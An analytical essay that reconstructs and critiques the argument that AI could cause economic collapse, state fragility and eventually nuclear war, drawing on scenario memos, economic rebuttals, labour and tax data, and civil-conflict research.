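# From AI-Driven Economic Collapse to Nuclear War: How the Argument Works and Where It Is Weakest

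## What the argument claims

The argument claims that artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to nuclear war by causing an economic collapse. Automation or some AI-related failure wrecks employment, output or finance. Governments then lose money and authority, states under strain go to war, and one of those wars ends in the use of nuclear weapons. Because people start the wars and use the weapons, the argument doesn't require an AI system with hostile goals or access to a missile. In better-known accounts of AI catastrophe, an AI system escapes human control or somebody uses one to build a weapon.

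Two terms need fixing before the argument can be set out. An economic collapse is a fall in output, employment or the working of payments and credit that is far deeper than an ordinary recession and that governments fail to reverse quickly. State fragility is a government's reduced ability to raise revenue, keep order and command the loyalty of its forces. The argument then has six links:

1. AI causes an economic collapse, or worsens one that has other causes.
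2. If the economy collapses, states are more likely to become fragile.
3. If states become fragile, or their people suffer severe hardship, war between states becomes more likely.
4. If states go to war, the war may grow large and draw in at least one nuclear power.
5. If a nuclear power is fighting a large war, the use of nuclear weapons becomes more likely.
6. If a state uses nuclear weapons, a global catastrophe may follow.

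Each link is a conditional claim that one step, if it happens, makes the next more likely. A reader who thinks an AI-driven collapse is improbable can therefore still accept link 2. Evidence that AI threatens millions of jobs supports link 1 but none of the later links. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) require every link in an argument of this kind to have its own empirical or theoretical support. They add that neither a financial collapse nor a regional war by itself implies human extinction.

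People also confuse the claim that AI adds to the risk of nuclear war with the much stronger claim that AI will probably lead to nuclear war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war over some period is 1 in 100, and that the prospect of an AI-driven collapse raises it to 1.5 in 100. That is a 50 percent increase in the risk of one of the worst events imaginable, but the event is still very unlikely. The weaker claim requires only that the links in the argument raise the probability of war, while the stronger one requires nearly every link to be close to certain, because the probabilities of the links multiply.

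Even the modest claim does not follow just because each step in the chain makes the next more likely. Economic collapse may make a state more fragile, and fragile states may on average get into more wars, but a state that can no longer pay or fuel its army may be less able to attack anyone. The claim therefore requires that the fragility that follows an economic collapse, and not just fragility in general, is associated with war. Each later link must meet the same requirement.

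The argument's first link is also uncertain, because AI could strengthen the economy instead of causing a collapse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) focuses on the risk that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could make war more likely. But it also considers the possibility that AI greatly speeds up economic growth, and that this growth eases international tension and encourages liberalisation.

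### The nuclear terms

Links 4 to 6 rely on a few ideas from nuclear strategy. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. It depends on the attacker believing that the victim could still carry out the threat, which is why strategists care so much about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that doubts its own second-strike capability has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses the weapons.

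Nuclear command and control is the people, rules, codes, sensors and communications that a state uses to guard its nuclear weapons and to order or withhold their use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, concluded in 2025 that the safeguards in these systems meant AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons. They acknowledged that this could change if AI enters the chain of decision or gains unauthorised access. The finding is reassuring about the risk of machines starting a nuclear war, but it has much less bearing on the six links, where a human government gives the order and command and control works as designed.

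### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

The published work closest to the whole argument is a thought experiment by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she objects that most writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects) picture a single abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system with the wrong goal. She calls this the decisive hypothesis.

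She contrasts it with the accumulative hypothesis, which holds that many smaller disruptions caused by AI build up over time and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. No single disruption has to look existential. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where individually trivial emissions add up to a significant effect.

Kasirzadeh borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance travels along the connections between parts, grows through feedback, and at some threshold tips the system into a different state. She applies this to the economic, political and military systems, which she treats as coupled. Automation changes labour markets and concentrates wealth, economic change alters politics, and military uses of AI feed back into both technology and the balance of power. Her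 argument depends mostly on this coupling, because the same disturbances would stay local if the three systems were well insulated from one another.

Her "perfect storm" scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new jobs have arrived, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Political constraints and corporate resistance to taxation have weakened universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, which use rival digital currencies and impose automated sanctions on each other, and AI trading systems have made markets prone to cascading failures. Disinformation and mass surveillance have destroyed much of the trust a government would need in an emergency.

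Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts set off economic crashes. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse, and protests and riots follow. Governments absorbed in their own crises can no longer coordinate a response.

War appears only at the end of the scenario, in about two sentences. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and states or armed groups "driven by desperation or opportunism" take aggressive military action, possibly with AI weapons and without legal restraint. Those two motives are the only mechanism offered for link 3. Desperation would lead the stricken state to attack, while opportunism would lead others to attack it. The scenario does not include nuclear weapons, which appear elsewhere in the paper as an example of an existential threat, an analogy for slowly accumulating danger and a model for regulation.

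Kasirzadeh describes links 1 and 2 in some detail, asserts link 3, hints at the first half of link 4, and goes no further. In her version of link 1, mass unemployment is the background condition, but the blackouts cause the crash. Someone could therefore doubt that job losses alone would bring down an economy without disagreeing with her.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be irreversible, since most economies were growing again within a year or two. This is less of a problem for the six-link argument than for hers, because the six-link argument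 ends in a global catastrophe, which need not be permanent.

The other objection Kasirzadeh considers is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting effects. She answers that the complexity is real and that a simpler model would hide it, and she calls for monitoring thresholds and using simulations to test and refine the hypothesis. That is a fair defence of studying the problem, but it is also an admission that the scenario is so far an illustration, and she attaches no probability to any of its steps.

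### AI as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) comes much closer to connecting AI with nuclear weapons, but its argument does not involve the economy. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which is something that may not be an existential catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or weakens the ability to respond. The standard example is a great power war, a war between technologically advanced and powerful states, which could push the combatants towards nuclear or biological weapons.

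They propose that ordinary AI, without any superintelligence, already acts as such a factor. They trace its effects on relations between states, companies and citizens, on the information people receive, and on cybersecurity. The nuclear route starts with relations between states. An AI arms race between two nuclear powers raises tension, and if the competition escalates and turns military, a nuclear first strike becomes more likely. Changes in cyber capability could add to this if one state gets better at protecting its own secrets or gains more access to its rival's. In their account, the route could end in nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the climate, with widespread famine and possibly extinction.

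In the paper's diagram of causes, tension between states contributes to five of the six sources of existential risk examined, so the paper argues that it deserves particular attention. The paper calls such conclusions highly uncertain, and the diagram contains no numbers. It also deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, so it identifies ways AI could raise nuclear risk without trying to establish the net effect.

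Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not include economic collapse among their pathways, nor job loss or financial crisis. The economy comes in mainly through China's rapid growth since 1979, which has fed Western alarm about a shift of power. In their account, a rival's success makes states nervous. If they are right, AI adds to the risk of nuclear war even if output never falters. That claim is important, but it does not support links 1 to 3.

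### Who argues the remaining links

Other writers each defend part of the argument. The best-known recent scenario for link 1 is a fictional memo dated June 2028, written by James van Geelen of the investment research firm Citrini and the entrepreneur Alap Shah. *Конец света от ИИ?* ("The end of the world from AI?", 2026), a Latvian news item from bb.lv, summarizes it. In that summary, companies replace office workers with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without supervision. The United States enters recession by mid-2027, and unemployment passes 10% in 2028. The government has to pay households more while it collects less tax from them, and demonstrators block the doors of AI companies. The summary covers link 1 and the first signs of link 2, but it does not include a war.

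Links 3 and 4 have fewer defenders, and a group of RAND researchers doubts that AI is a likely cause of war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) is relevant to part of link 4 because it hypothesizes that conflicts outside the great powers make war between great powers more likely. It considers shorter decision times, heightened threat perception and the erosion of norms as factors common to several routes. It does not estimate the risk of great power war, and it starts from existing conflict rather than from poverty that might lead to conflict.

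More has been written about link 5. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes rushing to build AI with general, human-like abilities, argues that AI could undermine deterrence. AI-based intelligence might reveal the positions of warheads, missiles and nuclear submarines, threatening the second-strike capability that depends on keeping them hidden. Reliance on AI in military decisions could also raise the chance of a major war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likewise treats a military AI arms race as a danger in itself, and attributes humanity's survival of the Cold War more to luck than to wisdom. Both works identify rivalry as the source of the danger.

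Link 6 depends heavily on how bad the outcome has to be. A RAND team studied whether AI could cause human extinction, and one of its members wrote in Scientific American that the team did not count "a simple global catastrophe or societal collapse" as enough. The team found that extinction, whether through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, would be very hard to bring about, though not quite impossible. This finding is a good reason for the argument not to claim extinction, but it doesn't cast doubt on the claim that a nuclear war could kill people on an unprecedented scale.

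A limited search found no author who defends all six links in order. The full chain is therefore a reconstruction from writers who were mostly arguing for something else, and it shouldn't be attributed to any one of them. Several describe dangers that arise side by side and converge, rather than a chain in which each leads to the next. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University, for instance, gives AI doomsday a high probability in *As an AI Scholar, I Am Now Putting a High Probability on an AI Doomsday*. His list of seven forces, as reported by the website Dear Hueman, begins with mass job displacement.

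Sienicki and Sienicki treat economic disruption and military escalation as separate channels that may interact, and they warn against concluding that one led to the other when both had a common cause. AI could put millions out of work and, independently, make nuclear rivals more afraid of each other. A war might then follow the economic collapse by a few years without being caused by it. To support the claim that collapse leads to war, evidence has to show that the collapse itself made war more likely, beyond any effect AI had on the military balance at the same time.

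## How AI could bring about an economic collapse

Link 1 has a difficulty that the later links don't, because automation that takes away people's wages also lets companies produce more with fewer workers, which ordinarily makes a country richer. For such a country's economy to collapse, something else has to go wrong. The gains might never reach people who would spend them, a credit crisis might cut off lending, or an attack might physically stop production.

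AI could cause an economic collapse in four main ways. Rapid job losses could reduce workers' income and therefore consumer demand. The lost income could also reduce tax revenue just as more people need benefits. An AI investment boom could end in a crash that spreads through debt. AI-assisted attacks could disable payments, markets or power grids.

### Job losses and falling demand

The fullest account of the first route is the fictional June 2028 memo in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (CitriniResearch, 2026). CitriniResearch presents the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction" and addresses it to investors who may be holding the wrong assets.

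The scenario begins in the software industry in 2026, when AI coding tools become good enough that a large company can threaten to build its own version of a program instead of renewing a $500,000 contract. Software firms have to cut their prices. Their customers are also laying off staff, and because software firms charge for each user, every layoff reduces their revenue. They respond by cutting their own workforces and spending the savings on AI.

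Other businesses with many office workers then do the same. Each firm is acting sensibly, but people who lose their jobs spend less, so the firms that sell to them earn less and cut costs further by buying more AI. CitriniResearch calls this a loop "with no natural brake". An ordinary recession tends to end on its own. If builders have put up too many houses, they stop, interest rates fall, and eventually building becomes profitable again. In the memo, weak demand doesn't slow automation, because firms buy AI to replace more expensive employees. A company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI.

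The jobs that disappear are mostly well paid, which makes the loss of demand worse. According to the memo, the top 10 percent of US earners account for more than half of consumer spending, and a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. The drop in spending is delayed because these households can live on savings for two or three quarters. Many of the laid-off workers then take worse jobs and push down wages there too. For example, one product manager goes from earning $180,000 to earning $45,000 as an Uber driver.

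The trouble then spreads to finance through private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies. These funds have lent heavily to software firms, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions, and in 2027 some of those firms default. Life insurers own many of the loans. Regulators then require the insurers to hold more capital against these loans, so the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent, share prices are 38 percent below their peak, and investors have begun to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market.

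The memo's scenario is not yet an economic collapse. Unemployment in the United States reached about 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, and a full mortgage crisis is still only a fear in the memo. For the economy to collapse, the decline would have to continue with no brake, so the case for collapse depends much more on the claim that there is no brake than on the memo's figures.

The memo alarmed investors enough that a large trading firm published a rebuttal. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) starts from the accounting identity that a country's output equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If output rises, at least one of the four must rise too. This accounting rules out the memo's "Ghost GDP", which is output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. In the example above,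 AI suppliers receive $15 million of the $30 million that employees lose, and the other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices.

The identity means that measured output can't boom while total demand collapses, but both can fall together in a recession. If the people who receive the $30 million save it, and nobody borrows those savings to invest, firms sell less and cut production until output matches the lower spending. In the memo, output does start to fall in early 2027. The disagreement is therefore about whether the profits from automation get spent.

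Citadel Securities accepts that owners of capital spend a smaller share of extra income than workers do. But it argues that demand would fall for long only if AI adoption accelerated sharply, AI replaced nearly all labour, governments did not respond, there was very little new investment, and computing capacity grew without limit. A recession can happen under less extreme conditions, as it did after the 2008 crisis. A collapse, however, has to last, and it is hard to see how one could if governments redistributed the gains from AI or companies reinvested them.

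The rebuttal also argues that the cost of computing could slow the replacement of workers. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing than firms use today, and the extra demand would push up its price. Firms would stop replacing people once the computing for a task cost more than a person. How soon that happens depends on how much cheaper AI is to begin with. CitriniResearch imagines an AI agent doing the $180,000 manager's job for $200 a month. At that price, computing could become many times more expensive before it would be cheaper to keep the manager.

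Economists raised other objections. Smith (2026), an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, pointed out that the memo contains no explicit model, so readers can't tell which assumptions produce the crash. He could think of two vaguely plausible ways for an AI productivity boom to crash the economy, including a financial crisis set off by failing business models, but thought neither was very likely. Mike Konczal, in a reply listed in Daly's *The Convergence Problem*, put the argument about distribution into formal macroeconomic models.

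Much of this depends on whether displaced workers will find other work. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, points out that labour's share of American income mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, even as computers and the internet arrived. CitriniResearch answers that every new job in the past needed a human, whereas a sufficiently general AI could do the new jobs too. We can't settle this from history, because no earlier technology had the ability that CitriniResearch assumes AI will have.

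### What the labour data show

So far, the American labour market does not look like it is collapsing. Unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, and ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) gives the rate a year earlier as 4.5 percent. The economy also grew quickly in the third quarter, at an annualised 4.3 percent, according to El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026).

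Hiring was much weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the Labor Department lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000. Even so, Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that the economy added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025. Retirements and tighter immigration have left fewer people looking for work, so some economists think unemployment could now hold steady with almost no new jobs.

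A low unemployment rate can hide people who have given up looking for work. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by about a million over the year. But the number of people outside it who said they wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, and we would expect that number to rise if AI were driving out large numbers of discouraged workers. Employment also changed little in information and in professional and business services, which include many of the office jobs that the memo predicts will disappear first.

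The clearest sign of harm is among workers early in their careers. In their "Canaries" study of payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind that of other workers. This could be the start of wider displacement, or firms could be hiring fewer beginners while keeping their experienced staff. Either way, the group is too small for its losses to pull down national demand.

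Layoffs that companies blame on AI are also small compared with the whole labour market. The Insider, a Russian news site, counts almost 135,000 job losses in the technology sector worldwide in the first part of 2026. Even if all of them had been in the United States, they would be less than 0.1 percent of its labour force.

This shows that in late 2026 the first route was still a forecast, but it doesn't refute the Citrini scenario, in which unemployment claims don't surge until the third quarter of 2027. Some of the labour market's strength also came from AI. Construction firms, which cut 4,000 jobs in 2025, added 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, and factories added 101,000, partly because companies were building data centres at nearly twice the previous year's pace.

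### The tax base

In Route 2, the same lost wages strain government finances. In December 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, brought experts to Washington to work through two scenarios in which AI improves rapidly over five years. In one, regulation and other obstacles slow its adoption. In the other, called "runaway diffusion", companies adopt it quickly and workers lose their jobs early. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that either scenario could reduce revenue from taxes on labour while governments needed to spend more on social support.

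Bloomberg's July 2026 article on the exercise included a RAND estimate of how much the US government depends on wages. Summaries of the article in The Insider and 72news.ru give the figure as 66 percent of federal revenue in 2024. RAND's own summary of *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025) puts labour's share at 84 percent, and Brookings' *Future tax policy* puts it at about three quarters.

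The estimates probably differ because they count different taxes. According to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, the 84 percent combines income and payroll taxes. This overstates taxes on wages, because Americans also pay individual income tax on dividends, capital gains and business profits. *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition*, from the newsletter View from the Peak, counts only the money collected through payrolls. Its unofficial tally for fiscal 2025 is $3.54 trillion, or 68 percent of the year's total federal revenue of about $5.2 trillion, which is close to the figure Bloomberg reported.

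Suppose total wages fall by a fifth. The same tally puts them at roughly $13 trillion, so workers would lose $2.6 trillion. The government collects about 27 cents in tax on each dollar of wages, so it would lose about $700 billion, or between 13 and 14 percent of its revenue. If taxes on wages make up 66 percent of revenue, a 20 percent fall in wages cuts revenue by 13.2 percent. If the right share were 84 percent, the loss would be nearly 17 percent.

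The figures in CitriniResearch's memo fit this arithmetic. Labour's share of output drops from 56 to 46 percent, a fall of about 18 percent. Multiplying that by 66 percent gives about 12 percent, which is how far federal receipts fall below forecast in the memo.

Government spending would rise at the same time. About 164 million Americans have jobs. If the wage bill fell because a fifth of them lost their jobs, 33 million more people would be out of work and unemployment would exceed 23 percent, roughly the level of the Great Depression. Paying each of the newly unemployed $20,000 a year, an invented figure, would cost about $650 billion. Together with the lost revenue, this would add $1.35 trillion to the annual deficit, or about 4 percent of US output.

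That is a very large sum, but the United States borrowed more during the COVID-19 pandemic, when its deficit reached about 15 percent of output. As CitriniResearch points out, however, everyone expected the pandemic to end, whereas workers replaced by AI might need support indefinitely.

The example also leaves out where the wages went. If all $2.6 trillion became profit taxed at an effective rate of 15 percent, the government would recover $390 billion, and the revenue loss would shrink to about $300 billion. If AI made the economy grow, revenue could rise even as labour's share fell. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) reports an estimate by Iselin and Nunn of Yale that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, by 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if income didn't shift from labour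 to lightly taxed capital.

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, reach a similar result for deficits. They estimate that an exceptional productivity boom could cut the federal deficit by about 5 percentage points of output by 2036, but that effects such as support for displaced workers and lower average tax rates could offset more than half of that reduction. ITIF goes further, saying the fall in labour's share of income needed to shrink total revenue "borders on implausible".

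These estimates don't contradict the $700 billion shortfall, because they describe economies in which total income keeps growing. The shortfall appears when total wages shrink and little replaces them. RAND's working paper adds another risk, that prices across the economy could fall if competition forces AI companies to charge only what their services cost to run. The government would then collect fewer dollars in taxes but owe the same amount on its existing debt.

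In this argument, lost revenue reduces output only indirectly, by weakening the government's ability to redistribute. Redistribution is the most obvious way to stop the fall in demand described in route 1.

### A crash in AI investment

Routes 1 and 2 depend on AI working extremely well, but a financial crash could happen because AI works less well, or earns less, than investors expected. Since these routes depend on opposite outcomes, they can't simply reinforce one another, but together they make link 1 possible in a wider range of futures.

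Companies were already spending heavily on AI in early 2026. Citadel Securities put their capital investment at $650 billion, about 2 percent of US output. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*, the IMF found that technology investment had reached its highest share of US output in more than two decades, so growth rested on a "narrow base". In the "concentration" scenario of the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), AI remains confined to a few large providers, returns level off, and the economy becomes vulnerable once investment peaks.

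A crash would first reduce AI investment. Halving the $650 billion invested would cut US output by about 1 percent, or somewhat less, because American companies import much of the equipment. Construction and factory workers whose jobs depend on data centres would be among the first to lose work.

Falling share prices would then reduce household spending. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, notes in *Progress and peril* that the value of shares relative to income has more than doubled since 2010, and that these gains have supported consumption. If people feel richer and spend more when shares rise, they are likely to cut back when shares fall.

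The worst damage would come through debt. AI companies have issued record amounts of it, according to the BIS, and private credit has helped pay for the data centres. If the data centres earn too little, borrowers default and lenders take losses. Lenders who have lost money, or who suspect that others have, stop lending even to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. A firm with healthy sales can then fail because nobody will renew its loans.

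How far the losses spread depends on who made the loans and how much they had borrowed themselves. When internet shares crashed in 2000, investors lost a great deal, but the recession that followed was mild because comparatively little of the money was bank debt. The mortgage losses of 2007 and 2008 caused a global crisis because they fell on heavily indebted banks. Private credit funds lock up their investors' money for years, so they don't face the kind of run that destroys a bank. CitriniResearch replies that life insurers supply some of this money, and that their regulators can force them to act when the loans go bad. That is a plausible weak point, although the defaults that expose it in the memo are fictional.

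A crash could do more damage because the economy is already under strain. The BIS has described AI as a counterweight to trade tensions and rising energy prices, and the end of the boom would remove that support. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said in August 2026 that AI investment was keeping American corporate earnings and consumer spending strong. The IMF had by then cut its forecast for world growth in 2026 to 3 percent, according to Polity's *IMF's Georgieva says global economy weathering energy shock, sees fiscal concerns* (2026).

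In *From AI boom to economic bust*, published in The Korea Times, an Oxford researcher treats the crash as inevitable and puts the cost of the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion, but expects only slower growth and potentially a recession. For an economic collapse to follow, the losses would have to disable much of the credit system, and governments would have to fail to rescue it. Governments rescued it in 2008, at great expense.

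### Attacks on payments and power

An AI-assisted cyberattack is the only one of the four routes that stops production directly. It is also the trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where it follows mass job losses. Financial authorities take at least part of the danger seriously. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists a May 2026 publication titled "Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks".

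An attack on payment systems would keep people from buying food and firms from paying wages, even if shops still had stock and employees could still work. If it also corrupted banks' records, customers unsure of their balances might rush to withdraw their money. An attack on financial markets would do less immediate harm to households, but banks and companies that rely on daily borrowing could run short of cash. A long power cut would be worse than either, since payments, communications, water and fuel supplies all depend on electricity.

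The effect on the economy depends mostly on how long the disruption lasts. Even an attack that stopped all production in a country for a week would directly reduce that year's output by only about 2 percent, and firms would make up some of the loss later. A 10 percent loss would require a standstill of more than five weeks. A real attack would leave much of the economy running, so to do that much harm it would have to last even longer or cause lasting damage, such as by wrecking equipment that takes months to replace or starting a run on the banks.

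AI could make this more likely by helping attackers hit more systems at once, because there might be enough repair crews and spare parts for one failure but not for dozens. But defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do and to restore systems faster. This route therefore depends on attackers gaining more from AI than defenders do, and keeping that advantage long enough to do lasting damage. If a government believed another state was responsible, the attack could also lead to war without an economic collapse, but that would be a different argument.

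### What central banks and treasuries can do

Central banks are best equipped to deal with a credit crisis. They can lend to banks that are sound but short of cash, buy assets that nobody else will buy, and cut interest rates. In October 2026 the US Federal Reserve's rate was between 3.75 and 4 percent, so the Fed could cut it by almost 4 percentage points before reaching zero. These measures can stop a panic, but they don't make bankrupt borrowers solvent or useless data centres profitable.

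Central banks can do even less about lost wages. CitriniResearch argues that low interest rates and asset purchases can repair the financial system but can't change the fact that an AI agent is cheaper than a manager. This is mostly right but overstated, because lower rates encourage spending and hiring throughout the economy, though they also make it cheaper to borrow for automation. Central banks also can't restore power after a physical attack, but they can keep banks supplied with money.

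Inflation may limit what a central bank is willing to do. In December 2026 economists at EY-Parthenon expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates, because prices were a greater worry than jobs. According to the BIS, AI also makes the signals that central banks use to judge the economy harder to interpret, because it affects demand and supply at the same time. A central bank that mistook falling demand for a productivity boom might cut rates too late.

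Treasuries are best equipped to respond to job losses because they can give money directly to people who have lost income. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* suggests more generous unemployment insurance, retraining, and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If AI has raised output, the country as a whole can afford these measures, but it is difficult to collect the money from whoever now has it.

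One option is to tax spending instead of wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, find that consumption taxes could become a main source of revenue if AI displaces human labour. The Insider reports Lockwood's estimate that replacing US income taxes would take a consumption tax of about 33 percent, which would be hard to introduce during a slump in consumer spending. Governments could also tax wealth or profits, but France failed to pass a 2 percent tax on fortunes above €100 million, and higher corporate taxes may only partly replace lost income tax, according to IMF economists cited in The Rio Times' *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (2026).

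A government can borrow while it argues about taxes, but not without limit. The IMF (2026) notes that debt in several advanced economies is the highest ever reached in peacetime. Economists often describe the change in a country's debt, as a share of output, with a simple approximation:

change in debt ≈ (r − g) × d + p

Here *d* is the existing debt as a share of output, *r* the interest rate on it, *g* the growth rate of the economy, and *p* the deficit before interest payments, also as a share of output. Suppose a government's debt equals a year's output, the interest rate exceeds growth by 2 percentage points, and the deficit before interest is 4 percent of output. Debt as a share of output then rises by 6 percentage points a year. If AI instead pushed growth 2 points above the interest rate, it would rise by only 2 points a year.

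AI could harm the economy before it delivers benefits. Barhoumi and colleagues explain that investors who expect rapid growth may push up interest rates before the growth arrives, which hurts heavily indebted governments. They add that current rates give little sign that investors expect such growth soon.

The United States can carry this burden longer than most countries because it borrows in a currency it issues. American states can't do the same, and in the Citrini memo investors begin to doubt the bonds of states that depend on income tax. Other countries also have less room to borrow than the United States. The IMF exercise found that under runaway diffusion, tax losses would be worst in countries that use AI services without producing them, which The Insider takes to mean everywhere except the United States and China. Those countries would lose the wages, while most of the profits would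 go abroad, where their tax authorities couldn't easily tax them.

The memo's example is India, whose software and services companies sell more than $200 billion of work abroad each year, largely because Indian programmers cost less than American ones. That advantage disappears once an AI agent costs less than either. In the memo's story, the companies lose those contracts, the rupee loses 18 percent of its value in four months, and by early 2028 the government is in preliminary talks with the IMF. India's central bank can issue unlimited rupees, but not the dollars the country needs to pay for imports. An AI-driven collapse is therefore easier to imagine in a country like India, which has nuclear weapons, than in the United States, where most of the scenarios take place.

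## How economic collapse affects governments and civil conflict

An economic collapse can lead to unrest, a change of government, civil war or state failure. Unrest means protests, strikes and riots. A change of government may come through an election or a coup, and the army and ministries usually keep working under the new leaders. In a civil war, organised armed groups fight the state. In a state failure, the central government loses its authority over much of the country, as Somalia's did in the early 1990s. Link 2 claims only that a collapse makes states more fragile, but most of the evidence concerns these four outcomes, because researchers can date a riot or a war more easily than they can measure an army's loyalty.

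### Three ways a collapse could weaken a state

Hardship reduces the income people give up by fighting. Someone who leaves a farm or a job to join a rebel group loses the income from it, which economists call the opportunity cost of fighting. If crops fail or employers close, the opportunity cost falls, and a militia that offers food and pay finds recruits more easily.

A collapse also reduces the government's revenue. Soldiers and police who go unpaid may desert or sell their weapons, and a government that closes clinics and schools gives people less reason to support it. The working paper *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2011) calls this the state capacity theory, which holds that states fall into civil war when they can no longer afford to suppress rebels or bargain with them.

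People also look for someone to blame. The established parties were usually in power when the crisis began, so voters may turn to parties that reject the political system or that blame foreigners and minorities, as many Germans did in the Depression. This can happen without an armed group, and in a rich country with a well-paid army.

Lost revenue could also make civil war less likely. If rebels fight to control the state's income, they have less to gain from taking over a bankrupt state. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether a collapse would make civil war more likely.

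The opportunity-cost mechanism fits an AI-driven collapse rather badly. The well-paid office workers who lose their jobs in CitriniResearch's memo may be furious, but they are unlikely to join a militia, and most rich countries have none to join. The mechanism fits better in a poorer country that already has armed groups and loses its export income because of AI.

### Why a temporary shock could matter more than lasting poverty

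Civil wars are more common in poor countries than in rich ones, and more common after a country's income falls. *Economic shocks and civil war* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2009) uses a formal model to show that a low opportunity cost of fighting explains the second pattern but not the first, although it seems to explain both.

Their reasoning is that lasting poverty shrinks the prize along with the cost of fighting for it. A stripped-down version of the model makes this easier to see. Two groups share a country. Each earns an income *y* this year and expects future income worth *V* in today's money. If one group attacks, the fighting destroys this year's output, and the attacker wins with probability *p*, which is above one half because striking first gives it an advantage. The winner takes both groups' future income and the loser gets nothing. Attacking pays if

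p × 2V > y + V

The left side is what a group can expect from attacking, and the right side is what it gets from peace. Suppose *p* is 0.55, *y* is 100 and *V* is 800. An attack is worth 880 and peace 900, so neither group attacks. If the country becomes permanently half as rich, an attack is worth 440 and peace 450, so there is still no reason to fight.

By contrast, a drought that halves this year's income but doesn't change future income makes an attack worth more than peace. An attack is still worth 880 to each group, but peace is now worth only 850. One group can't solve this by paying off the other, because each would need at least 880 to stay peaceful, or 1,760 in total, and peace gives them only 1,700 to share.

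Chassang and Padró i Miquel then assume that each group has its own imperfect information about the economy, and find that mutual fear makes a bad shock more dangerous. A group that would prefer peace may attack because it suspects its rival has seen worse news and is about to strike.

The model's implications for an AI-driven collapse depend on what people expect afterwards. If they think the country will stay poor, *V* falls along with *y*, and the collapse gives them no new reason to fight. If they expect AI to make the country very rich, and think that whoever holds power will control the wealth, *V* rises while *y* falls, and both changes favour an attack. Chassang and Padró i Miquel were not writing about AI, and this extension of their model applies only where some group could plausibly seize the state by force. In such a country, a collapse might be more likely to cause civil conflict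 if people expect AI to bring great wealth than if they expect lasting poverty.

### The evidence from rainfall

It is hard to test whether falling incomes cause civil war, because civil war also lowers incomes. Investors who expect a war may leave before the fighting starts, so showing that the economy shrank first doesn't prove that the decline caused the war.

*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) used rainfall to separate the economy's effect on conflict from conflict's effect on the economy. War doesn't affect rainfall, so if dry years bring both lower incomes and more fighting, the fighting can't have caused the drop in income. The method requires an economy that depends heavily on rain. Sub-Saharan Africa suited it because farming was a large part of the economy and the median country irrigated only 1 percent of its cropland.

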